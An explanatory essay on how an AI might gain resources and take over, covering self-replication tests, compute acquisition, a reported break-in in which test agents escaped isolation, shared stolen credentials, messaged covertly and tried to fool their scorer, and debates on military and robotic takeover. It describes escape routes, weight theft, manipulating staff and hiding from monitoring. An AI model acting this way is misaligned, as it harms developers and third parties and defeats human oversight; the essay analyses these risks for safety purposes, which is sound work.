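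METR's author reports that the trial's result nevertheless surprised most of the specialists and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that lack of skill was only one of the obstacles. Their estimates also converged after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

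Safeguards hindered some participants more than others in these studies. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. In the RAND hacking trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts. The studies covered different subjects and used different measures, so they don't show whether safeguards are improving.

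### Helping a person and acting alone

The laboratory result does not show that an AI is a long way from doing anything dangerous in the physical world, so it is limited evidence about takeover. Novices with a frontier model usually failed at basic laboratory work, but they chose the questions, judged the answers and did everything by hand. They could have failed even if the AI knew what to do.

Zhang and colleagues found that on most of their tests, the best model working alone scored higher than novices with AI help. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. About half of the assisted novices expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and some may have rejected good advice. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%.

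An AI working alone would also have weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents by giving them the records of 20 real research projects and asking them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria came from what the laboratory had actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible decision. Even so, Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could reveal knowledge an agent had failed to use. An expert could easily supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

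An AI that directed experts would avoid many of the novices' problems, because experts could handle the equipment and recognise a failed experiment. OpenAI tried something close to this with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard laboratory method, analysed the results and revised its ideas over several rounds. The test was harmless and fairly simple. Experts could probably do the most with AI's help, but they are also the group researchers know least about. METR's author says that trials of AI's effect on expert teams would be substantially harder to run than the novice trial, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

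Automated laboratories reduce the need for manual work. For *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and laboratory instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The person who requests an experiment may need little skill, but only because these other people supply it.

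These projects show that a trial of novices can't settle whether an AI could run a laboratory in secret or use one to take control of anything, because an AI in such a laboratory would not depend on a novice's hands or judgement. The projects don't show that an AI could do either. An AI that needed human help would do better to find a trained technician than an undergraduate with a chatbot. The trials did not test whether an AI could persuade or pay a technician to help, or hide what the work was for.

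## How an AI could gain resources it was not given

An AI that starts with few resources might be able to gain more. It could use an email account to look for paid work, spend its earnings on renting chips, and use the chips to run more copies of itself, which could look for more work. It could also steal resources it couldn't buy. Each of these steps could fail, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

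### Tests of whether an AI could copy itself

The UK's AI Security Institute studied the problem by breaking it into parts. AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for autonomous replication, in which an AI makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI worked backwards from that outcome to four things the AI would have to do:

- obtain its own weights from wherever its developer keeps them;
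- set up working copies on new machines;
- obtain the money or compute to run those copies;
- keep its access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control.

The *RepliBench* paper covers these with 86 tasks in 20 families. AI agents attempted them in a sealed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. In one task, an agent had to open an Amazon cloud account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it had to get past security of varying strength to copy a model's weights to a different server.

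In 2025 the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of independent attempts has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). An AI could retry some steps indefinitely, such as opening an account, but it might get only one chance to steal its weights from a company that was watching.

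The models AISI tested were good at renting cloud machines and handling cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up lasting copies of themselves and to steal model weights protected by realistic defences. AISI concluded that they could not yet replicate on their own. It added that the tests are better at ruling replication out than at confirming it, since a model could pass every test and still fail to combine the skills. Some scores may have been too low because a few models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue.

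Those results are now old. Transformer reports that AISI had found fast increases in self-replication capabilities by its December 2025 trends report, although on simplified tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, compared *RepliBench* with another 2025 study and found that they gave weak evidence for opposite conclusions. Neither study showed an AI keeping itself running without human help through a realistic series of obstacles.

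### Earning or stealing money

Money would be the most flexible resource for an AI, because it can buy compute and human help. The main barrier in AISI's tests was the identity checks that banks have to run on customers. Every model failed completely at fooling even a simple one. AISI concluded that the models would have great difficulty using ordinary finance without a human helper, but expected better image generation to improve their results. The models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but the simulations didn't include victims calling the police or banks investigating afterwards.

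Honest work might pay for an AI's chips, at least on paper. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, or $48 a day. By Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, OpenAI got the work of about 15 digital workers from each chip that was running models. Each would have to earn

$48 ÷ 15 ≈ $3.20 a day

to cover the rent. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, where a chip supports less than one digital worker, the figure is nearly $60.

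An escaped AI that tried to earn money by working would have trouble finding customers. Unless it had some unusual skill, people could legally buy the same work from its developer, who has far more chips and probably lower costs. The AI's profits would be thin, and it would need clients who didn't ask whom they were hiring. It could avoid the competition by stealing, but then banks, police and victims would have a reason to look for it.

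### Renting or taking compute

Renting may be the easier way for an AI to get more compute, since *RepliBench* found that models could already do most of the work of renting it in 2025, and some providers do few checks on customers. One participant in an online debate about escaped AI said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without an identity check.

An AI could also take over computers by hacking into them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, entering each through a different weakness. According to the website Live in the Future, the Qwen model succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with about 6% for Opus 4 a year earlier.

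The Claude figures refer to models installing copies of Qwen, not of themselves, and the models never had access to Anthropic's weights. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, which was one of the hardest parts of *RepliBench*.

Size is another obstacle. Shrunk to four bits per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. A trillion-parameter model shrunk the same way would need about 500 gigabytes, most of the memory of a server with eight H100s. So the models that could run on almost any machine they broke into are much weaker than the ones people worry about most.

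A program that uses a weak AI model can still spread by trying repeatedly. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program that researchers released into an isolated test network, using a language model that needed only one graphics processor. Its individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying until one succeeded, and there was no central machine for defenders to switch off. Spreading would be harder on real networks, where people notice and repair problems. Palisade considers that a person might release such a program on purpose, or that an AI might start replicating on its own. It notes that current AI systems may not yet have any lasting motive to replicate, while a malicious person would have a motive to release one.

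### Paying or persuading people

A human helper could do physical tasks for an AI, provide a legal name and show their face for a bank's identity check. That would remove the barrier that stopped every model in AISI's identity test. But helpers can change their minds, talk to friends or get caught, and one who discovers what the work is for may go to the police.

An AI might get more from someone who doesn't see themselves as helping it than from a willing accomplice. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them extra affordances or permissions. An employee would need much less persuading to approve a plausible request for wider access than to help commit a crime. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 made headlines for trying to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It was seeking one approval, which is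 far short of recruiting a loyal following.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best real evidence about AI systems gaining resources comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

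OpenAI intended to keep the agents offline and isolated from each other, but it let them install software from an internal package store. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could use the store to leave messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some acted as coordinators. Some pressed others to ruin their own chances at a task for an experiment that might help the group.

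The agents used flaws in the package store to reach the internet, where they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shared them with the others. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they found more credentials. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

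METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score them, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the correct flag for any task. They expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it, and spent days looking for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI had never included. The agents could have submitted their flags at the start for full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

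Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July then led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team noticed the messages in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents that were using the package store this way, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

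METR's account has its own limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the period left out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. That is a serious gap, because the takeover is the closest thing so far to an AI gaining power inside its developer.

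### What the agents gained and what they lacked

The break-in shows how access can spread. OpenAI gave the agents a way to install software, which led in turn to contact with one another, internet access, an outside base, stolen credentials and access to another company's servers. A list of what the agents could do, made on the first day, would have missed nearly all of this. The agents also gained compute by pooling processing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests, and agents whose time was running out could pass their work on to others.

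The agents gained little else that a takeover would require. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes them as acquiring money or human helpers. During the break-in, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. When their credentials stopped working, some agents noted this and waited. They were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to keep what they had taken or to hide from people.

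Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was much more alarmed. In a personal commentary, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover Cotra describes, agents would first set up a hidden, lasting operation inside their developer, then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents would come to control how it built AI, and by then governments and armed forces might depend on its systems. Cotra expects that agents will probably be capable of setting up the hidden operation within six months, which is a much smaller claim than predicting a takeover in that time.

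The 50% figure is a feeling about how much agents' behaviour has changed, and nobody has a way to measure how close they are to a takeover. The remaining steps also differ in kind, because they require a company, and then governments, to keep handing over work for months or years without discovering what is wrong. But Cotra is right that the agents' poor secrecy is not very reassuring, since they put a lot of effort into deceiving an automated scorer they had imagined and could have put the same effort into deceiving people.

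*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, warns against inflated claims and emphasizes how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI's findings partly support this. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Poor management and dangerous agents can also both explain the attack. Better management would have stopped these agents, but the attack also required capabilities that AI agents did not have a few years ago.

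### How much compute an escaped AI could get

AI safety researchers disagree about what would happen if an AI escaped and tried to survive on its own. Some think it could obtain a meaningful amount of compute. People sell and rent chips all over the world, often with few checks, and a country that tightened its rules might only send the business elsewhere. If the AI spread itself over many small, separate groups of machines, it might be as hard for police to eliminate as hacker networks are. Researchers who argue this way claim that people would struggle to shut the AI down completely, but they don't generally claim that it could take 5% of the world's chips.

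Others reply that an AI could survive an escape without gaining much power. It would be cut off from most chips, and the more chips it used, the easier it would be to find. Meanwhile, developers would keep building better models. To keep up with them, the AI would have to improve itself as quickly with a tiny fraction of their compute.

A rough calculation suggests that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than a leading AI company. Suppose it rented 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, costing about $17.5 million a year. By the earlier conversion, these chips could run about 15,000 digital workers at the level of GPT-5. That could support a lot of crime, but OpenAI had about 1,700 times as many chips at the end of 2025. If OpenAI quadrupled its fleet every year and the escaped AI still had only 1,000 chips, the ratio would be more than 27,000 after two years. To hold the ratio at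 1,700, the AI would need 16,000 chips by then, costing $280 million a year.

The sceptics have the stronger case as long as developers keep racing ahead. Their opponents' best reply is that an escaped AI could gain on companies if the world became frightened and decided to slow down, because the AI would ignore the limits that companies obeyed. That prospect might make governments hesitate to slow down at all. The sceptics answer that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also restrict the supply of chips. That would probably keep the AI small, but finding every copy might be harder than getting a few large companies to stop.

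### Why an AI inside a developer worries people more

Escape is a difficult way to get compute, and an AI at work inside its developer wouldn't need it. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that people used to dismiss worries about AI by saying it would have to get billions of dollars of compute by "magic". Companies then bought the compute in the ordinary way. The four parts of *RepliBench* look very different from inside such a company:

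| What the AI needs | After an escape | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights | It must steal them past the company's security | The company already loads them onto its machines |
| Working copies | It must set them up on unfamiliar hardware | The company starts copies for its own purposes |
| Money or compute | It must earn, steal or rent | The company pays |
| Lasting access | It must hide from police, cloud companies and the machines' owners | It must hide from the company's monitoring, which its own work might let it weaken |

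This is why many researchers worry more about an AI that stays where it is. In early 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. In July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure within two weeks of a test starting.

The same arrangement also helps people, because the developer owns the machines, keeps the records and can switch everything off. No government could switch off copies scattered around the world. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, so that even its own researchers couldn't use it. An AI inside a company has many more resources within reach and only has to evade that company, so much depends on how closely the company is watching.

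### Limiting what an AI can reach

If a takeover requires resources, people can reduce the danger by choosing carefully which ones an AI can reach. Stix and colleagues build their "playbook" on this idea. They think researchers understand too little about AI systems' capabilities and inclinations to rely on controlling those, so they focus on where operators deploy a system and which affordances and permissions they give it.

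Before deployment, operators should ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. They should consider every action an affordance would make possible, and give it to the system only if the task needs it. The system should have only the permissions it needs for the job, a long-standing rule in computer security known as least privilege.

The Hugging Face case shows both the value of this advice and how hard it is to follow. One reader of Cotra's commentary asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to anything. That would probably have prevented the break-in. But the agents needed software packages for their tasks, and OpenAI had chosen the package store as a safer alternative to open internet access. It had tested the arrangement but did not know about the flaws the agents found. A company can't consider every action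 an affordance makes possible if the AI is better than its staff at finding them. Removing the affordance is safer but usually makes the system less useful.

That loss of usefulness creates pressure to loosen the limits. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to push AI into more important settings with wider access, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". Some AI systems would then have, or could get, enough resources to cause a loss of control as soon as something went wrong. Either bad goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger this, so giving AI good goals would not remove the danger. They think society is unlikely to avoid such a threat forever and would have to keep holding it off through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Their argument is theoretical, without probabilities, and gives little idea of how long those measures might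 work.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training, isolated its test machines more thoroughly and moved staff to security work. It said these measures brought significant cost and delays to its research. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Any false alarm that takes longer to explain will delay the company's research, and its competitors don't have to follow the same rule.

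## Physical infrastructure and what automation changes

OpenAI could pause its training because the company controls the machines its AI runs on, and people keep those machines working. An escaped AI would similarly depend on other people's machines. RAND listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among the requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. An AI seeking only control could let people keep maintaining the machines, as long as they were willing.

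### What keeps an AI running

A data centre needs some of this work urgently but could go without other parts for years. The times in the table are rough because sites differ in backup power and spare parts.

| What the AI needs | Work that people do | How soon their absence would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, treat water, fix leaks | Minutes after a breakdown |
| Electricity | Run power stations, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
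| Working hardware | Replace faulty chips, cables and power supplies | Months, as faults build up |
| New hardware | Mine and refine materials, run chip factories, build data centres | Years, as old chips wear out |

Repairs are frequent but less urgent than they might seem. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them, or roughly six a day, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even if every one of those problems had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, Meta would have taken about five years to lose half its chips. Training is also unusually fragile because one bad chip can stop the whole job. An AI running as thousands of separate copies would lose only the copies on the failed chip. Without people, it would probably run out of electricity or cooling long before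 it ran out of chips.

Wind and solar power would make electricity supply easier to maintain, because they need no fuel deliveries. *China built an AI campus's first phase* (Linford, 2026) describes a wind-powered site in Inner Mongolia that the research firm SemiAnalysis visited. Envision finished the first 120 megawatts, about 6% of the power that OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025, within a year and at about a fifth of what it would have cost in the United States. People can evidently build this infrastructure quickly, but they still need mechanics to maintain the turbines.

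Construction remains one of the least automated industries, according to *Gravis Robotics* (Rob, 2026). Gravis, a Swiss start-up that has raised $200 million, adds software to excavators that builders already own instead of designing new machines. If this approach works widely, AI could control a lot of heavy equipment without anyone manufacturing millions of robots. Someone would still have to refuel and repair the excavators.

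New chips would be the hardest thing for an AI to make alone. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that each contain about 100,000 parts. Many other companies supply the parts, chemicals and gases. An AI that somehow seized TSMC's factories intact would still need all those suppliers and their workers.

### Steckler on the difficulty of seizing an army

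An AI that wanted to control this infrastructure by force would have to deal with the armed forces that protect it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) argues that this is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, takes incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in seriously but doubts that they are early steps towards an AI overthrowing governments.

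For that to happen, Steckler writes, an AI would have to want military power, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and deal with people careless enough to let it. It could try to get that power in several ways:

- take over weapons that armed forces already have, probably drones and other systems that they had handed over to AI;
- make its own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading people to manufacture them;
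- get armed forces to stand down by threatening or manipulating their leaders, or by controlling something as dangerous as the US nuclear arsenal.

Steckler's best evidence concerns existing weapons. The United States has over 2 million troops, and about 750 bases in some 80 foreign countries and territories. The military has thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment, keep it physically secure and don't connect it to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones, and says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of that equipment even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

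Today's drones wouldn't help an AI much either. Pilots fly most of the "AI-enabled" ones, which use narrow AI built for a particular job, not a general-purpose frontier model. Somebody has to switch on a small attack drone before it flies, and crews load larger ones onto catapults. An AI that wanted to seize the US arsenal would therefore have to wait for the military to replace much of its equipment with technology that, in Steckler's view, is still theoretical.

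The US military is usually slow to modernize. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horses obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects the same bureaucracy, budget disputes and attachment to old equipment to delay any handover to AI, which would give people time to learn about the risks.

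Steckler also worries that talk of takeover could be counterproductive, because military officials may dismiss a story about AI conquering the world. They already have reasons to care about unreliable AI in weapons, and many of the measures that would address that problem would also make a takeover less likely.

The argument about existing equipment is convincing for the present. Steckler's broader case is weaker because it depends on how several obstacles combine. Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of them, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three things have to go wrong and each has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But a frightening arms race could make all of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a race, in which each thing has a 90% chance of going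 wrong, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now

0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18%

These invented numbers illustrate why a long list of obstacles is less reassuring if a single cause could remove most of them. They don't show that Steckler's conclusion is wrong.

### Kaveh on materials and logistics

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could become better than the best humans, but questions how and why they would then cause a near-total extinction. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) complains that people who predict extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science of superintelligence and only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies.

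Kaveh thinks these writers treat the physical world as if an AI could hack it like a computer. A program can copy itself in seconds, but moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. An attack on people everywhere at once would also need enormous preparations, which somebody would probably notice. Writers on AI safety sometimes compare a superintelligence to a chess player who will win even if nobody can predict the moves, but Kaveh replies that a chessboard has no friction or shortage of materials.

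Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its plan to cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By then it has enough robots to manage without human workers. Kaveh finds this timetable highly unrealistic and thinks the same of extinction at any point in the foreseeable future.

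Secrecy is less of a problem for *AI 2027* than Kaveh's summary suggests. In the scenario, the US government uses its AI to industrialise and build the robots openly, because it believes the AI is on its side. Only the final attack has to be secret. The objection about materials is harder to answer, since government approval doesn't make trucks deliver cement any faster.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If human-level AI arrives later, the factories will too. A delay of five or ten years would refute the 2030 date and give people much more time to prepare, but it would do little to support the "probably ever" in Kaveh's title.

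### The reply that people would do the work

People who worry about AI takeover usually expect the AI to get most of what it needs from human workers, companies and governments, rather than to start with only its own robots.

Karnofsky, who projected that several hundred million AIs could run at once, argues that they could be dangerous even without bodies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, because they could earn money, hire others and operate machines remotely. He expects AIs to be in a stronger position, since companies would want to use them throughout the economy and might let them operate cars, robots and military drones.

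The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would behave well most of the time. He compares them to people under a government they hate, who avoid hopeless attacks until enough of them can rise up together. The AIs would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, because their servers would be an obvious weakness. Human allies could buy land and rent servers for them, which would look like an ordinary business. AIs could also fake their work at a large company and use its machines as a base. As the base grew, it might become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with some small countries.

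Karnofsky offers this as an example of how a takeover might go, without claiming that events would follow it closely. The most doubtful part is the cooperation between AIs. One reader replied that AIs in different companies would need a way to trust one another, and that anything providing it would probably help people check on them too. Kaveh's objection also applies once the base starts making weapons, because a factory needs deliveries and a lot of electricity.

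MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, argues that an AI may not need a secret base, because people will give it control of power grids, finance and other important systems since it works better than what they had before. For example, an investment firm that follows a good AI's advice without checking it makes far more trades, and more money, than one whose staff study every recommendation. By the time an AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it will probably be running much of the economy.

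Taking control back would then be painful. Suppose a hospital starts using AI and saves 200 lives a week instead of 100. If it removed the AI, 100 more people would die each week, even though the hospital would only be returning to what everyone had recently accepted. About 700 people died in the Texas power failure of 2021, and the author expects any government that planned to do similar damage on purpose to meet fierce opposition. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, US officials considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for a minute instead.

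The essay's conclusion that a fast, large-scale shutdown is "realistically impossible" is too strong. Refusing a tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of how people would react to a mortal threat, as the author partly admits. In spring 2020, many governments closed schools and businesses within weeks because of Covid-19, at great expense and despite angry disagreement about the danger. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and customers managed without them. But companies had only recently started using those models and could switch to others. Withdrawing every advanced model after ten years of dependence would be much harder.

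Cotra applies the same idea to armies. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes rogue agents gradually taking control of an AI company that governments and armed forces had come to depend on. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why they might become so dependent. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. This has already begun in software, where AI finds flaws so quickly that developers use AI to repair them. If intelligent drones could hunt down anyone in the world, police might need drones too. Eventually every country's armed forces might rely wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI.

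At that point the AIs running rival armies might cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals. Cotra also describes a danger that doesn't require AIs to have bad goals. If AI research sped up enormously, a company a few months ahead could have vastly better systems than its competitors, and the police and the army might depend entirely on that company. If it had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on systems that were like foreign double agents. Cotra suggests making companies sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would check that they do. One reader thought it more likely that a government would take over the company first.

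Steckler cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of such stories. As with Cotra's armies, somebody has to order the robots, pay for them, and let an AI command enough of them to defeat everyone else.

### How much authority people will hand over

Steckler and Cotra disagree about whether and how quickly armed forces will give AI much more authority, though they could agree about every tank and drone in service today.

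*Beyond Belief* (Hill and Gerras, 2024), an essay published by the US Army War College, argues for an "empowered" military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. It argues that moral objections have seldom stopped people from developing terrible weapons and shouldn't limit the development of this one. It also warns against confusing what armies should not do with what they cannot do. The essay isn't US policy, but it shows that the idea has supporters inside the institutions that Steckler expects to resist it.

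Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Robert Sparrow, goes further and describes AI as already directing weapons with minimal human oversight. This can be reconciled with Steckler's account, because an army can let a narrow system pick targets while pilots fly the drones and crews launch them. This arrangement can kill innocent people without giving a frontier model the means to seize an army, but it does get officers used to acting on a machine's judgement.

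An AI can also influence crewed, offline weapons through the people who decide where to send them. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, cites a CNN story about a false intelligence report that "almost started a war", according to CNN's sources. US forces had produced the report with AI's help, and it said that a Chinese ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. The United States had apparently sent aircraft to attack the ship before human intelligence exposed the mistake.

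Nothing in the CNN story suggests that the AI wanted a war. Its mistake still got further than Steckler's list of physically secure equipment would suggest, because nobody needed to hack the pilots. But people found the error before anyone fired, which supports Steckler's view. A deliberate deception might be harder to catch than a mistake, but it would still have to fool analysts with other sources of information.

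Armies can change faster than the US cavalry did. Ukraine made hardly any military drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and about two million in 2024. It was fighting for survival, and the new drones were cheap. The United States is not fighting for survival, so its peacetime habits may be a good guide to its behaviour until it faces a war it might lose. Even Ukraine has given up little authority over its drones, since people still fly most of them.

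Davidson and colleagues describe military AI as one route to a coup by humans, which gives governments another reason to keep people in the chain of command. A parliament that feared its own president could want human soldiers even if it didn't fear AI.

The risk of a takeover depends most on whether people could withdraw the authority they had given to AI. An air force that let AI fly its planes could go back to human pilots if it had kept enough of them trained, but not if it had closed its flying schools ten years earlier. Steckler's examples suggest that armies give up old skills slowly, which is usually a weakness but would make it easier to take authority back from AI.

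### Robots and how fast their numbers could grow

Factories suit robots because the same task comes up thousands of times in the same surroundings. A robot that packed one car part a minute with a 96% success rate would still fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. It might still be useful, but people would have to be nearby to deal with the failures it couldn't fix itself.

General-purpose language models can also help control robots. An early example is SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022 and tested on kitchen jobs with a wheeled, one-armed robot. A language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up, would be as the next step. Another program estimated whether the robot could carry out each skill from where it was, and SayCan chose the skill with the best combined score. Robots that maintained power stations and data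 centres would also have to cope with worn parts, dirt and slippery floors, and repairing a power line in a storm would be much harder than the kitchen jobs.

Robots are also few compared with human workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, many of them arms fixed in one place. *The industrial explosion*, an analysis by Forethought, put the number of humanoids ever made at under 100,000. That count is out of date, but even several times that number would be tiny beside a global workforce of more than 3 billion people.

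Forethought thinks the number of robots could grow very quickly once robots can do every job involved in making more robots. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. To estimate how fast fully automated industry might grow, Forethought compared the value of US manufacturing's buildings and machines with the sector's annual output. The buildings and machines were worth about twice the annual output, so if all the output went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that. Forethought's estimate is about a year, though it says doubling might take a few years in practice.

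Growth could then speed up as engineers learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. The table applies these guesses to an increase from 100,000 humanoid robots to a billion, or about one for every three or four human workers.

| Growth in the number of humanoids | Time from 100,000 to a billion |
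|---|---|
| Doubling every six years | 80 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years |
| Doubling in a year at first, then twice as fast after every five doublings | 8 years |
| The same, but twice as fast after every three doublings | 6 years |
| The same, but twice as fast after every doubling | 2 years |

Except in the top row, time is counted from when robots can do all the necessary work themselves, and nobody has built robots like that. People could enlarge the starting population, though, by converting car factories. At most of these rates, Kaveh would still be right about 2030. The faster rates give little support to the idea that a machine economy could never grow large enough to do without people.

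These estimates are very uncertain. Forethought suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because fruit fly and rat populations can. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence when nobody knows whether they apply to AI. It points out that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI could become but have hardly examined how long particular technologies would take to build even with unlimited expert labour.

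Epoch AI knows of only one public study that does this properly. Its author, Damon Binder, designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its stock of such systems within weeks. That weakens the objection that a lack of energy would delay everything else. But Binder's calculation assumes abundant robot labour, which an AI would lack at the start.

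### The control threshold and the independence threshold

Sceptics of AI takeover who point to clumsy robots and believers who point to obedient institutions are often talking about different levels of automation. An AI crosses the control threshold when it has enough automation and authority to take control while people still do the physical work. It crosses the independence threshold when machines can keep it running and build their own replacements without human labour.

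| | Control threshold | Independence threshold |
|---|---|---|
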